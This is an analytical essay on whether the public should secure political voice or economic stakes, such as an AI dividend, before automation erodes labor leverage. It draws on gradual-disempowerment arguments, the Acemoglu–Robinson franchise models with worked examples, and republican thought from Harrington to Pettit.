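# Political voice or economic stakes first: which protects people once automation removes their labor leverage

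## The question and the two answers

Labor leverage is the power people have because others need their work and they can withhold it. Strikers use it against employers. Whole populations have it, less visibly, over governments that depend on their taxes and military service. Artificial intelligence may weaken or end this power if machines come to do most work better and more cheaply than people. Economists, political theorists and people in the AI industry disagree about what the public should secure before that happens. Some put political power first, and others income or property.

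A public that still has some bargaining power, but expects to have less each year, can press for two things. One is an AI dividend, a regular payment to citizens funded from the profits, taxes or shares of AI companies. The other is lasting control over the AI companies and the state, through board seats, powers to block decisions, and elections that change what governments do. The public may not get both, because a movement that wins one large concession often has little strength left for another, and owners who want to stay in charge have a reason to offer money instead of control.

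Versions of the payment are already under discussion. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggested a universal basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and mentioned universal capital accounts as another route.

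Both would be economic stakes, meaning claims on income or assets, as would land, shares and public benefits. Political voice is effective power over collective decisions, whether through votes, office, organization or seats on governing bodies. The franchise, the legal right to vote, is only one part of it. Company shares can provide an economic stake, a voice or both. A share normally brings money and governance rights, meaning rights to vote the share, appoint directors or block decisions, but a contract can separate the two, so that citizens receive the income while somebody else votes. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the budget or to citizens, separates them in much the same way, because the people who direct the fund vote its shares.

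### How people could lose their leverage

Labor is an unusual source of power because nearly everyone has some. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that "brains are not accumulable per capita". A rich person can buy a thousand houses but has only one brain. Far fewer people own much capital, and fewer still own AI services, so a shift of income from labor to AI moves power toward a small group even if nobody plans it.

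In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how such a shift could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces human labor and thinking in each, until they can no longer reverse the loss. They assume that these systems serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, buying, boycotting and striking. The systems also need people in order to run, so those in charge have to keep the population productive and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need does more than elections to keep the systems serving people, and that observers overlook it "because we have never seen its absence".

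Automation would weaken the leverage people have as workers, taxpayers, and soldiers or police. A strike works because the employer has nobody else to do the job. Once an AI system can do it, a strike no longer stops the work, and the firm saves the strikers' wages. The effect through taxes would be slower. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has to care whether they are educated, healthy and willing to pay, but if its revenue came from AI profits, it would have to care mainly about AI. Soldiers and police are the last check on a ruler, who cannot treat a population too badly if the troops come from it, because they may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove that risk for the ruler, and Amodei likewise expects trained human soldiers to object to unlawful orders more readily than a fully automated drone army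 would.

This can happen without a coup or any plot by people or machines. A company that keeps humans in every decision loses business to a rival that does not. A state automates its administration and army because other states are doing so. Each choice looks sensible to the person making it. Elections go on as before, but officials depend on AI for advice, drafting and enforcement, and voting has less and less effect.

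Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps more comfortable than now, on capital income or public payments, while their influence over economic and political decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A generous dividend could prevent absolute disempowerment for as long as somebody pays it, but it would not stop relative disempowerment.

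Amodei, who heads an AI company, raised this worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that if that need goes, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working".

This argument is about incentives, and its best real-world support is an analogy with rentier states, which live on oil or other rents instead of their citizens' taxes and tend to answer less to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, draws the same comparison but asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are wealthy by world standards and whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. People in both countries have had an economic stake for decades with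 very little political voice. The analogy therefore supports the claim that voice weakens when a state does not need its people's taxes, but it gives much less support to the claim that destitution follows.

### Work in late 2026

Workers have not yet lost their labor leverage. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) puts US unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026 and quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who judged the economy to be at or very near full employment. But it also reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, that the labor force had shrunk by a million in a year, and that hourly wages had risen 3 percent over twelve months while inflation was 3.7 percent. Real pay therefore fell, which does not usually happen when workers are in a strong bargaining position.

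The clearest sign of change is in office work. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people firms never hired, and they caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation back RAISE US, which prepares workers for an AI economy (Axios, *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push*, 2026), so AI developers are helping to pay for research on harm their own products may cause.

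New graduates seem to be affected most. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for those whose degrees are most exposed to AI. But Semafor cites a study by the company Ramp in which firms that adopted AI enlarged their workforces by 10.2 percent over two years, though firms that are already growing may simply be the most likely to adopt it. Workers' share of output has fallen to a record low, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Most people who want work can still find it, and can still withhold their labor, but they are gaining less from that power.

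One response is to preserve workers' leverage. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment and to spend the proceeds of AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. His reason, as quoted by Irwin and Brown, is that "tighter job markets give workers options". This works as long as people would miss the work if it stopped, as when striking carers leave patients without care. If a machine could take over the same afternoon, the job would be closer to a public benefit that people work for, and whoever funds it could withdraw it like any other benefit.

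### The two claims

The law assigns formal (*de jure*) power, such as a vote or a seat in parliament. Actual (*de facto*) power comes from wealth, force or organization, regardless of what the law provides. A union that shuts down a port in an illegal strike has actual power without formal power, while a voter in a rigged election has only formal power. Labor leverage is a form of actual power, and it has long backed the formal powers of ordinary people.

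A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because the promiser will be unable or unwilling to break it later. Suppose a government facing mass strikes promises every citizen a payment for life, and ten years later strikes no longer work. If the government still pays, something other than the strikes must be making it keep its promise. Amodei unintentionally illustrates the problem when he advises billionaires to support a well-designed tax because otherwise they will "get a bad version designed by a mob". That advice is sound only while the mob can impose a tax.

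The voice-first view holds that people should secure political power before economic gains, because they need that power to protect the gains. Income granted by others lasts only as long as those others wish. A public that controls the state can vote itself a dividend, raise it, and restore it after a bad government has cut it, but receiving a dividend gives the public no comparable way to gain control of the state. The economists' model of commitment formalizes this argument. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government that becomes the main distributor of AI wealth gains economic leverage over its citizens, who once had such leverage over it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, presents a confident version of the view. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment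 are political.

That assumes the point in dispute. People may well keep the formal power to vote, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state will still obey the vote once it no longer needs the voters. A constitution is also a promise that the state could break.

On the stakes-first view, people should gain material security first, because political power depends on it. Rights mean little to people who depend on someone else to live. A tenant whose landlord can evict at will, or a claimant whose benefit an official can stop, can vote but has good reason to be careful how they do it. Such people lack material independence, meaning enough of their own to live on without another person's permission. Republican thinkers long regarded this independence as a condition of free citizenship. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) cites a related complaint from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who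 wrote that despite universal suffrage "American voters were powerless against owners".

Polanyi's remark poses a problem for the simplest stakes-first politics because it concerns power over economic life, which a monthly payment does not give. A dividend that a government can stop next year fails the test of material independence, just as a revocable wage does. The stakes-first case is therefore strongest for assets that are hard to take away, and the voice-first case for forms of control that are hard to undo. How far either survives once nobody needs people's labor is a separate question, but both require protection that lasts longer than the bargaining power that won it.

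### Three meanings of "first"

People who say that political voice or an economic stake should come first may mean that it should come earlier, that it matters more, or that it brings about the other. Someone can believe that the vote matters more than money and still want the money to arrive sooner, because people struggle to campaign when they are hungry. One can also come earlier without causing the other. Most British workers had the vote before they had a welfare state, but a world war and decades of union organizing also came in between.

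If the public has enough leverage left for only one large victory, its choice depends mainly on whether political voice leads to economic stakes or the reverse. If voice reliably produces stakes, the public should use its remaining leverage to win voice and expect the income to follow. If people with secure incomes reliably go on to win political power, it should take the assets. If neither produces the other, the public has to decide which it could better bear to lose. Data can inform that decision, but the public would still have to judge how much each one matters.

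Timing matters more because people may be losing their leverage. *Position* argues for passing taxes on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The same reasoning applies to any reform the powerful would rather avoid, including a change in who controls them.

### What the evidence can settle

Formal models can be used to test whether an argument is consistent, such as whether rulers would keep paying a promised income after citizens lost the threat that secured it. The results depend on assumptions about what rulers and citizens want and can do, and those assumptions may not fit any actual country. The best evidence about causes comes from places and people that gained either political voice or an economic stake at a known moment. Researchers can check whether spending on newly enfranchised people rose after they got the vote, and whether households that received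 cash or land became more active in politics than similar households that did not.

Some groups in history have also had one without the other for a time. Most freed people in the American South got no land when the men among them got the vote, and Black South Africans after apartheid are another example. Such cases can show how badly having only one may fail, though each was also shaped by circumstances particular to its time. Comparisons across many countries show whether democracy or development usually comes first, but are less able to show what caused what. The record of public dividends and employee shares is most relevant to AI proposals because it can show how long payments last when the recipients have no control over the payer.

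In nearly all of these cases, somebody still needed the people's work. Where votes or property seem to have protected them, labor leverage may have provided part of the protection, so a past success for either side is weaker evidence about an automated economy than it appears. Failures are harder to interpret. The vote could not protect people whom planters needed in the fields, but planters wanted that labor cheap and obedient, which gave them a motive to take the vote away. An owner of machines might not have that motive, so this failure doesn't show that the vote would do even less for people whom nobody needs.

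## Why a promise of income may need votes behind it

During the nineteenth century, rich elites in several European countries gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. They could have tried to keep the peace by handing out money without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) explains the choice as a problem of credible commitment, because poor people would not have believed that the money would keep coming once they were no longer a threat. This is the main formal argument for the voice-first view, though in some cases of the same model the elite gives money without votes, or gives nothing.

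### How the model works

The poor are a majority of the population, with share λ, and the rest are a rich elite. Everyone owns some capital, which stands for land, machines and skills. A unit of capital produces A in the market economy or a smaller amount, B, at home or in informal work. The state can tax only market income. It taxes everyone at the same rate and pays everyone back the same sum, so the rich lose and the poor gain. The highest useful tax rate is (A−B)/A, because above it people would keep more by moving their capital out of the market, and the state would collect nothing.

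In the model, a revolt always succeeds but destroys wealth. In each period there is a chance q that a share μ of the wealth would survive a revolt, and the poor could then divide it among themselves permanently. Otherwise a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody revolts. A low q represents poor people who are badly organized and rarely a threat.

In the model, each period begins with everyone learning whether a revolt would be worthwhile for the poor. The elite then either extends the franchise or keeps power and sets the tax, and the poor decide whether to revolt. Once the poor have the vote, a poor voter sets the tax at the highest useful rate in every later period. Real majorities often vote for a lower rate. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away.

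These are large simplifications, and in a later book Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) admit to using Occam's razor "rather brutally and heroically". Another important assumption, in the main version of the model, is that people act only on present circumstances. A past promise therefore has no force of its own, and the elite stops paying when the danger passes.

Suppose that 80 percent of people are poor and own 1 unit of capital each, while each rich person owns 6. Average capital, H, is then 2. Let A be 1 and B be 0.6, which puts the highest tax rate at 40 percent. At that rate a poor person's income rises from 1 to 1.4 per period and a rich person's falls from 6 to 4.4. Suppose also that half the wealth survives a revolt (μ = 0.5) and that people value each period's income at 0.9 of the previous period's (the discount factor, β = 0.9). In a period when revolt is possible, the present value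 of all a poor person's future income is as follows, where hᵖ is a poor person's capital.

| Outcome | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The elite concedes nothing | Ahᵖ/(1−β) | 10 |
| Highest transfers, but only in periods of threat | [Bhᵖ + (A−B)H − β(1−q)(A−B)(H−hᵖ)]/(1−β) | 10.4 + 3.6q |
| Revolt | μAH/[λ(1−β)] | 12.5 |
| Democracy | [Bhᵖ + (A−B)H]/(1−β) | 14 |

The elite loses everything in a revolt, so it will concede whatever it must to prevent one. If it concedes nothing, the poor will revolt, because revolt is worth 12.5 to them and the status quo only 10. Whether transfers are enough to prevent this depends on q, the chance that the poor can threaten revolt in a given period. If q is 0.1, even the highest transfers are worth only 10.76, and the poor would rather revolt. They receive 0.4 today, but they know that the next payment may be a long way off. If q is 0.8, the highest transfers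 are worth 13.28, and the elite can keep the peace with a tax of only about 30 percent. The promise is credible because the poor will usually be able to enforce it again next period. Revolt and the highest transfers are worth the same to the poor when q is about 0.58. Below that, according to the original paper, the elite extends the franchise, which is worth 14 to the poor because it gives them the power to set all future taxes.

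People who often pose a threat are therefore less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labor movement, built a welfare state, while Britain and France, where unions and socialists were weak, extended the franchise. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes Bismarck as having "purchased the 1880s with social insurance while banning the party he was outbidding". The contrast is not so clear, because German men over 25 had the right to vote after 1870. But landlords controlled much of the rural vote and parliament could not appoint ministers, so German workers mainly lacked actual power rather than the right to vote.

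### The correction

The original paper's main proposition was wrong. It held that below the threshold, 0.58 in this example, the elite would always give the poor the vote at the first threat. But if the poor expect that, the elite could offer them the highest transfer now and put off giving them the vote until the next threat. The poor might accept, since they would expect to get the vote soon anyway.

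The same numbers can be used to calculate how soon the next threat must come for the poor to accept a transfer now and wait for the vote. Let W be the value, in a calm period, to a poor person who expects the vote at the next threat. Then W = 1 + 0.9[14q + (1−q)W], which gives W = (1 + 12.6q)/(0.1 + 0.9q). Accepting the transfer adds 0.4, and the total passes 12.5, the value of revolt, when q is about 0.12. Above that point, the elite would do better to postpone the vote, so the poor cannot reasonably be certain of getting it at the next threat. Up to q = 0.58, they cannot reasonably expect the elite to postpone it forever either, because transfers alone are worth less than revolt.

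When q is between 0.12 and 0.58, both sides therefore randomize in the only equilibrium. At q = 0.3, the elite extends the franchise in about a quarter of the periods when a threat arises and offers the highest transfer in the others. The poor respond to that offer by revolting about 6 percent of the time. An equilibrium in which the elite always extends the franchise when threatened exists only when q is below 0.12.

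Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) revised the proposition in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. Acemoglu (2026) presents the corrected version in his lectures *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, where he varies the cost of revolution instead of q. He finds the same pattern, with a middle range in which reform is uncertain and revolution occasionally occurs. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach discusses the error in Broadstreet's *A Bit More about Theory in Historical Political Economy*. He and three co-authors also commented on the correction in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020). They let the elite grant any amount of representation, instead of all or none, and found that this amount closely follows the probability of enfranchisement in the corrected model. In that model, rarer threats still favor votes over money, but a sensible elite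 doesn't always avoid revolution.

The assumption that breaking a promise has no consequences makes a bigger difference. Acemoglu and Robinson drop it in an appendix to the 2000 paper. If the elite misses a payment in a calm period, the poor refuse to settle for money at the next threat, and the elite has to give them the vote. Fear of this can keep an elite paying. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that their general result still holds with a lower threshold, but in the worked example the threshold is much lower, about 0.15 instead of 0.58. At q = 0.3, the elite would keep to a bargain that pays each poor person 0.4 in periods of threat and about 0.16 in calm ones.

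A public without votes can therefore hold a government to a promised income if it will fairly often regain the power to punish the government for breaking its promise. People who are permanently losing their labor leverage can't expect to regain that power. The argument for securing political voice first is therefore strongest for them, as long as they can still make a threat when they bargain.

### When the elite need not concede

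If only 35 percent of the wealth would survive a revolt, instead of half, revolt is worth 8.75 to a poor person. That is less than the 10 they already have, so the elite concedes neither votes nor money, however often the opportunity for revolt arises. In this example the elite makes concessions only when more than 40 percent of the wealth would survive. Above 56 percent, revolt is worth more to the poor than even democracy, so democracy cannot prevent it. A public may get the vote while its threat is strong but unlikely to return, and then get nothing, rather than a smaller concession, once its threat is too weak. Automated armies could make the threat that weak.

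An elite can also use force. Acemoglu's lectures add repression to the model, at a cost of some share of everyone's income in each period of threat. In this version, democracy emerges only where repression is expensive enough, and high inequality makes repression more attractive because the rich have more to lose from voters' taxes. Repression looks even more attractive in the worked example, where a rich person's income is worth 44 under democracy. If q is 0.1, repressing every revolt would leave that person with 48.6, even if it cost all of their income each time. If q is 0.3, the rich would repress if it cost them less than about 72 percent of their income.

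Rare threats make money an unconvincing substitute for votes, but they also make repression more attractive over the long run because the elite seldom has to use it. The original model includes only the first effect, so its prediction that weakly organized people get the vote depends on something else preventing the elite from using force, such as soldiers who might refuse to fire. In a separate paper on the choice between democratization and repression, Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that an elite that gives way may go all the way to democracy because people may take a smaller concession as a sign of weakness and demand more.

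### What happened in Britain

Britain extended the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and unrest preceded the first two reforms in particular. Rural laborers rioted in 1830, and crowds rioted in Hyde Park in 1866 during a sharp economic downturn. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Acemoglu and Robinson quote this as evidence that fear of revolution drove the 1832 act. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make other errors in presenting the evidence.

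The 1832 act fits the model poorly. It raised the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson note that, in their model, a partial extension has no value as a commitment unless it makes the poor the majority of voters. They suggest that a version with a middle class could explain gradual reform. The 1867 act fits better because it increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency.

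The changes that followed look broadly like the redistribution the model predicts. In 1867 the state collected 8.12 percent of national product in taxes, and by 1927 it was collecting 18.8 percent. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. The Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901.

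But most of this fall came before the Liberal government of 1906 to 1914 introduced public pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance, so those programs cannot explain it. Acemoglu and Robinson also credit a growing proportion of skilled workers, and they acknowledge that historians dispute the inequality figures. The tax figures are better evidence that voters used their power, although they span sixty years and a world war. More recent cross-country work that Acemoglu reports in the lectures finds that democracy raises taxes and government revenue but has a much smaller effect on inequality, or none.

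Reform may also have had causes other than fear, such as the spread of Enlightenment ideas about equality. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mattered for women's suffrage, but they doubt that ideas explain why poor men got the vote, since those ideas had circulated across Europe for decades and Germany and Sweden democratized much later than France and Britain. Competition between parties is another possible cause. The Conservative leader Disraeli passed the 1867 act after helping to defeat a milder Liberal bill, perhaps hoping that grateful new voters would support his party. But the act enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the Conservative countryside, which makes that motive less plausible, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think that both parties saw reform as unavoidable and fought over its terms.

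A third possibility is that the middle class wanted allies against the aristocracy. There is little sign of this in Britain, where all but a few radical members of Parliament feared that workers would tax them too. In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) point out that peaceful democratizations are hard to explain if a wider franchise only reduces the elite's influence. On their account, as Acemoglu summarizes it, a broader electorate can reduce the trade in favors between politicians and small groups of voters, which harms the elite too. Reform can happen without threats if part of the elite gains from it.

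### A test in Russia

Some statistical evidence suggests that the threat of revolution leads elites to extend the vote. *Crisis without Collapse* cites research by Aidt and Jensen finding that franchise extensions across Europe between 1820 and 1938 followed signs of revolutionary threat. This timing doesn't show that elites extended the vote because promises of money had failed. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* that unrest could equally lead to handouts or repression. The distinctive prediction of Acemoglu and Robinson's model is that an elite facing constant unrest should concede less representation than one facing occasional unrest.

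Dower and colleagues tested this in Russia, where Tsar Alexander II created elected local councils in 1864. The councils could levy taxes and spend the money on schools and health care, and the law fixed the number of peasant seats in each district. The researchers compared these seats with the frequency of peasant unrest from 1851 to 1863 in 365 districts. Peasants who had rebelled more often did receive fewer seats. By their main estimate, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of unrest reduced the peasants' share of seats from 48.3 to 38.5 percent.

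A simple comparison of districts shows a difference of only about one percentage point. The larger figure comes from using the historical extent of serfdom to predict unrest. This method corrects for gaps in the records, but it is valid only if serfdom affected the allocation of seats solely through unrest. Using religious divisions instead gives a similar but less precise estimate.

The same researchers also tested the model's explanation for this pattern and found evidence against it. According to the model, frequent unrest should have done more to bring peasants new schools in districts without councils, where the government could buy peace only by spending, but it did less there. Dower and colleagues know of no existing model that fits both findings. Gehlbach's preferred explanation is that officials kept rebellious peasants out of the councils for fear that they would use state institutions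 to rebel further. If so, Russia's rulers withheld political voice because it was useful to the people who wanted it, and the credibility of promised money had little to do with the decision.

### If the elite can take the vote back

The vote solves the problem of credible commitment only if democracy lasts. In the worked example, a coup that ended redistribution for good would be worth 16 to a rich person, more than two and a half periods of untaxed income. Poor people who foresee this incentive will value the vote less. If they put the chance of such a coup at more than about 7 percent per period, democracy is worth less to them than revolt, and extending the vote no longer prevents a revolt.

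*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) includes a second model that allows for coups. Both coups and revolutions become more likely in recessions, when people lose less income from political disorder. The elite compares that loss with the taxes it would escape by retaking power. The poor can try to prevent a coup by cutting taxes, but now they are the ones who cannot make a credible promise, because they could raise taxes again after the recession.

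When inequality is low, voters want only moderate taxes, and the rich would lose more from a coup than they would save in taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson call such a democracy consolidated. When inequality is higher, democracy may be semi-consolidated, meaning the poor can keep the vote only by taxing the rich less during recessions. When it is higher still, even a zero tax during a recession doesn't prevent a coup, and the country alternates between democracy and elite rule. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912 and lost democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, returning to democracy in between.

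Redistributing land or education can make democracy safer in this model. Once poor people own more, they vote for lower taxes, and the rich have less reason to overthrow the government. Economic stakes therefore help protect political voice, even in a theory meant to explain why people need the vote. But the rich can anticipate the reform and may overthrow the government before it takes effect. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

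### Land instead of votes

Governments have also redistributed land without granting democracy. South Korea redistributed 50 percent of its agricultural land in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed 24.6 percent between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared that the communist advance in China would encourage revolt at home. Ch'en Ch'eng, then Taiwan's governor, later recalled that the island's villages "were showing marked signs of unrest and instability". Inequality was relatively low in both countries afterwards, and neither became a democracy until much later.

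The 2000 paper explains this with a version of the model in which people can invest only if they can afford a fixed minimum outlay. Only the rich can, so inequality grows. A transfer too small to change that reduces the threat of revolt for a while, but when the threat returns, the country is more unequal and money is less likely to be enough. Acemoglu and Robinson see Germany as an example, with social insurance in the nineteenth century and full democracy only in 1919. If a single transfer is large enough for the poor to start investing, their wealth grows along with that of the rich. Inequality then stops rising and revolt becomes no more tempting, so the elite can meet later threats with money as well and never has to give up power.

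Redistributing land is the stakes-first path within a theory usually cited in support of putting political voice first. Land has an advantage over a promised income because the government hands it over once, so recipients need not rely on anyone to pay them again next year. They still have to rely on the government not to take the land back, but the model assumes that the elite can tax the poor and cannot seize what they own.

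*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) gives one reason an elite might respect the property of people outside it. Secure property encourages those people to invest, and the elite gains from their investment without sharing political power. The incentive is weaker when the elite belongs to a minority identity group. It also depends on owners using their property in ways the elite wants. The farmers who received land in South Korea and Taiwan farmed it, so their governments had this reason to let them keep it. Owners whose work and investment added nothing to the elite's income would need some other protection.

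## Why free citizenship was thought to need independent means

The governments of South Korea and Taiwan gave farmers land without giving them democracy. Republican writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries wanted people to have land for the opposite reason, because they thought nobody could be a free citizen without it or some other secure living. Republicans in this sense valued self-government and freedom from masters, and have nothing to do with the American party. Their argument is the philosophical basis of the stakes-first view:

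1. People who live by another person's permission can lose their living if they displease that person.
2. People in that position will often vote, speak and act as the other person wishes, even if nobody threatens them.
3. Free citizens must be able to vote, speak and refuse according to their own judgment.
4. Free citizens therefore need a living that nobody else can take away at will.

Landlords' influence over their tenants' votes was a common problem in eighteenth-century England, because people voted in public and landlords could see their choices. In *Tucker's Blackstone* (1803), the Virginia judge St. George Tucker described English boroughs where tenants had to vote as their lord directed.

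James Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), applied the idea to whole countries. "He who wants bread is his servant that will feed him", he wrote, so a man who feeds a whole people rules them. Harrington therefore expected government to follow the ownership of land. If one man owns all of it, or three quarters, the country is an absolute monarchy. If a nobility owns that much, it is a mixed monarchy. If so many people own land that no small group outweighs the rest, it is a commonwealth. He thought any other arrangement needed force to hold it together and would not last long.

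Harrington was answering Thomas Hobbes, who held that agreements bind nobody without a sword to enforce them. Harrington replied that somebody has to hold the sword, and that an army "has a great belly, and must be fed". Landowners could feed an army, so military power would also end up with them. He wanted a law to keep landownership from becoming concentrated. He thought money was a weaker basis for power than land because it moves too easily, though he made an exception for trading states such as Holland and Genoa.

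Britain did not follow this pattern. A few thousand families still owned most of the land when the reforms of 1867 and 1884 gave many working-class men the vote. Industry had become a rival source of wealth by then, but the new voters owned little of that either. They did have labor leverage. Harrington's theory leaves out that kind of power, so it explains poorly how workers got the vote, but it may be a better guide to a country that no longer needs their labor.

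### Excluding dependents from the vote

In 1647, after the first English Civil War, officers and soldiers of the parliamentary army met at Putney to debate a new constitution with the Levellers, a radical group. A county voter then had to own freehold land worth 40 shillings a year. Colonel Thomas Rainborough argued that even the poorest man in England owed no obedience to a government he had no voice in (*The Putney Debates, 1647*). Henry Ireton, a senior officer, defended the property test. He wanted voters to be "men freed from dependence upon others" because he thought dependent men would give their liberty away (*The Putney Debates*, a fuller transcript).

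Maximilian Petty, a Leveller, wanted a much wider franchise but agreed to exclude servants, apprentices and people living on alms. He said such people "depend upon the will of other men" and would not dare to offend them. Spartacus Educational's *Putney Debates* reports that the two sides eventually compromised on votes for all men except servants and alms-takers.

The jurist William Blackstone gave a more careful defense of property tests in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). He accepted that everyone, "however poor", should have a vote if they were likely to use it freely. But he argued that rich men could control the votes of very poor people, so giving them the vote would give the rich more votes. Excluding the very poor would make the remaining voters more equal. On this reasoning, poverty matters only because it puts a person's vote under someone else's control, and anything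 that ends that control removes the reason for exclusion.

The 40-shilling test was a bad measure of independence. Blackstone estimated that 40 shillings could support an independent man in the fifteenth century, when Parliament set the figure, but that by his own day it took 20 pounds, ten times as much. Petty had complained at Putney that a man with a lease worth 100 pounds a year could not vote, because he did not own a freehold.

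Supporters of property tests also feared that poor voters would take the property of the rich. Colonel Nathaniel Rich warned at Putney that people without property outnumbered the rest by five to one and could vote to equalize estates. This fear is hard to reconcile with the argument from dependence, since servants who vote as their masters wish will not vote to divide up their masters' land. James Madison treated the two dangers as alternatives. In the 1787 Constitutional Convention's debate on the *Qualifications of Suffrage (August 7, 10)*, he predicted that a future majority without property would either combine against owners or, more probably, become tools of the rich. Anyone who excludes poor people for fear that they will combine against owners is excluding them because they might vote independently.

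Property owners lost nothing by excluding dependents from the vote, and the practice lasted. Britain denied the vote to people on poor relief until 1918. If a country applied that rule to a universal AI dividend, it would disenfranchise everyone.

### Giving everyone property

Others concluded from the same premises that the law should prevent dependence. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted no citizen to be rich enough to buy another, and "none poor enough to be forced to sell himself". This did not require equal wealth, but it did require limits on the rich as well as help for the poor. Rousseau thought laws had to keep promoting equality because circumstances always tend to destroy it.

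Thomas Jefferson wrote in Query XIX of his *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) that "dependence begets subservience and venality". He preferred farmers to craftsmen because craftsmen depended on the whims of customers. His *Draft Constitution for Virginia* (1776) would have let men vote if they owned 25 acres in the country or a quarter of an acre in town, or if they paid local taxes. It also would have let adults who had never owned 50 acres claim enough public land to reach 50, "in full and absolute dominion", so a man too poor to vote could claim the land he needed to qualify.

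Jefferson's draft constitution required the government to buy that land from its Native owners first, and its ban on slavery protected only people who arrived later. *'Nature is of God'*, a critical study of Harrington's influence, argues that Jefferson's agrarian program was built on slavery and the dispossession of Indigenous nations. Virginia adopted a different constitution, which kept the existing property test and granted no land.

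Thomas Paine, in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), denied that the right to vote depended on property. He criticized the new French constitution for limiting the vote to people who paid a direct tax, and predicted that candidates would pay the tax for poor men in exchange for their votes. The tax requirement, meant to keep out voters under someone else's control, would then create more of them.

Paine had a different reason for wanting everyone to have some property. He argued that the earth had originally belonged to everyone and that private landownership had deprived most people of their share without compensation. He proposed to pay every person, rich or poor, 15 pounds at the age of 21 and 10 pounds a year from the age of 50, as "a right, and not a charity". The money would come from a tax of 10 percent on inheritances, and about twice that where there were no direct heirs. Paine took the prime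 minister's estimate that England's wealth was 1.3 billion pounds and assumed that a thirtieth of it changed hands through deaths each year. On those figures, the tax would raise about 5.7 million pounds a year. The English radical Thomas Spence thought this far too modest and replied in *The Rights of Infants* (1797) that the people of each parish should own its land together and share the rent.

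### Modern versions

Jefferson's ideal landowner often owed his independence to the labor of slaves or servants. In *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015), the political theorist Alex Gourevitch describes how nineteenth-century American workers tried to extend that independence to everyone. The Knights of Labor, the largest labor organization of the 1880s, argued that workers without property could change employers but would still have to obey one. Higher wages would not change that, so the Knights wanted cooperatives that workers would own and run. Freedpeople in the South demanded land for a similar reason. These labor republicans wanted control over their work as well as income from it.

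In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices as they please. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind. In a later essay Pettit defends a basic income on these grounds, since people who can afford to leave a job need not put up with an employer's petty abuse. But they must have the income as a right, because if it depended on a government's goodwill, the government would dominate them instead.

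Karl Widerquist argues in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013) that freedom includes the power to refuse to work for others. Like Paine, he holds that property law prevents people from supporting themselves with resources they could otherwise use, and he wants the state to pay them an unconditional income large enough to live on. This income would let people live without a master even if nobody wanted their work, but it would not restore their labor leverage.

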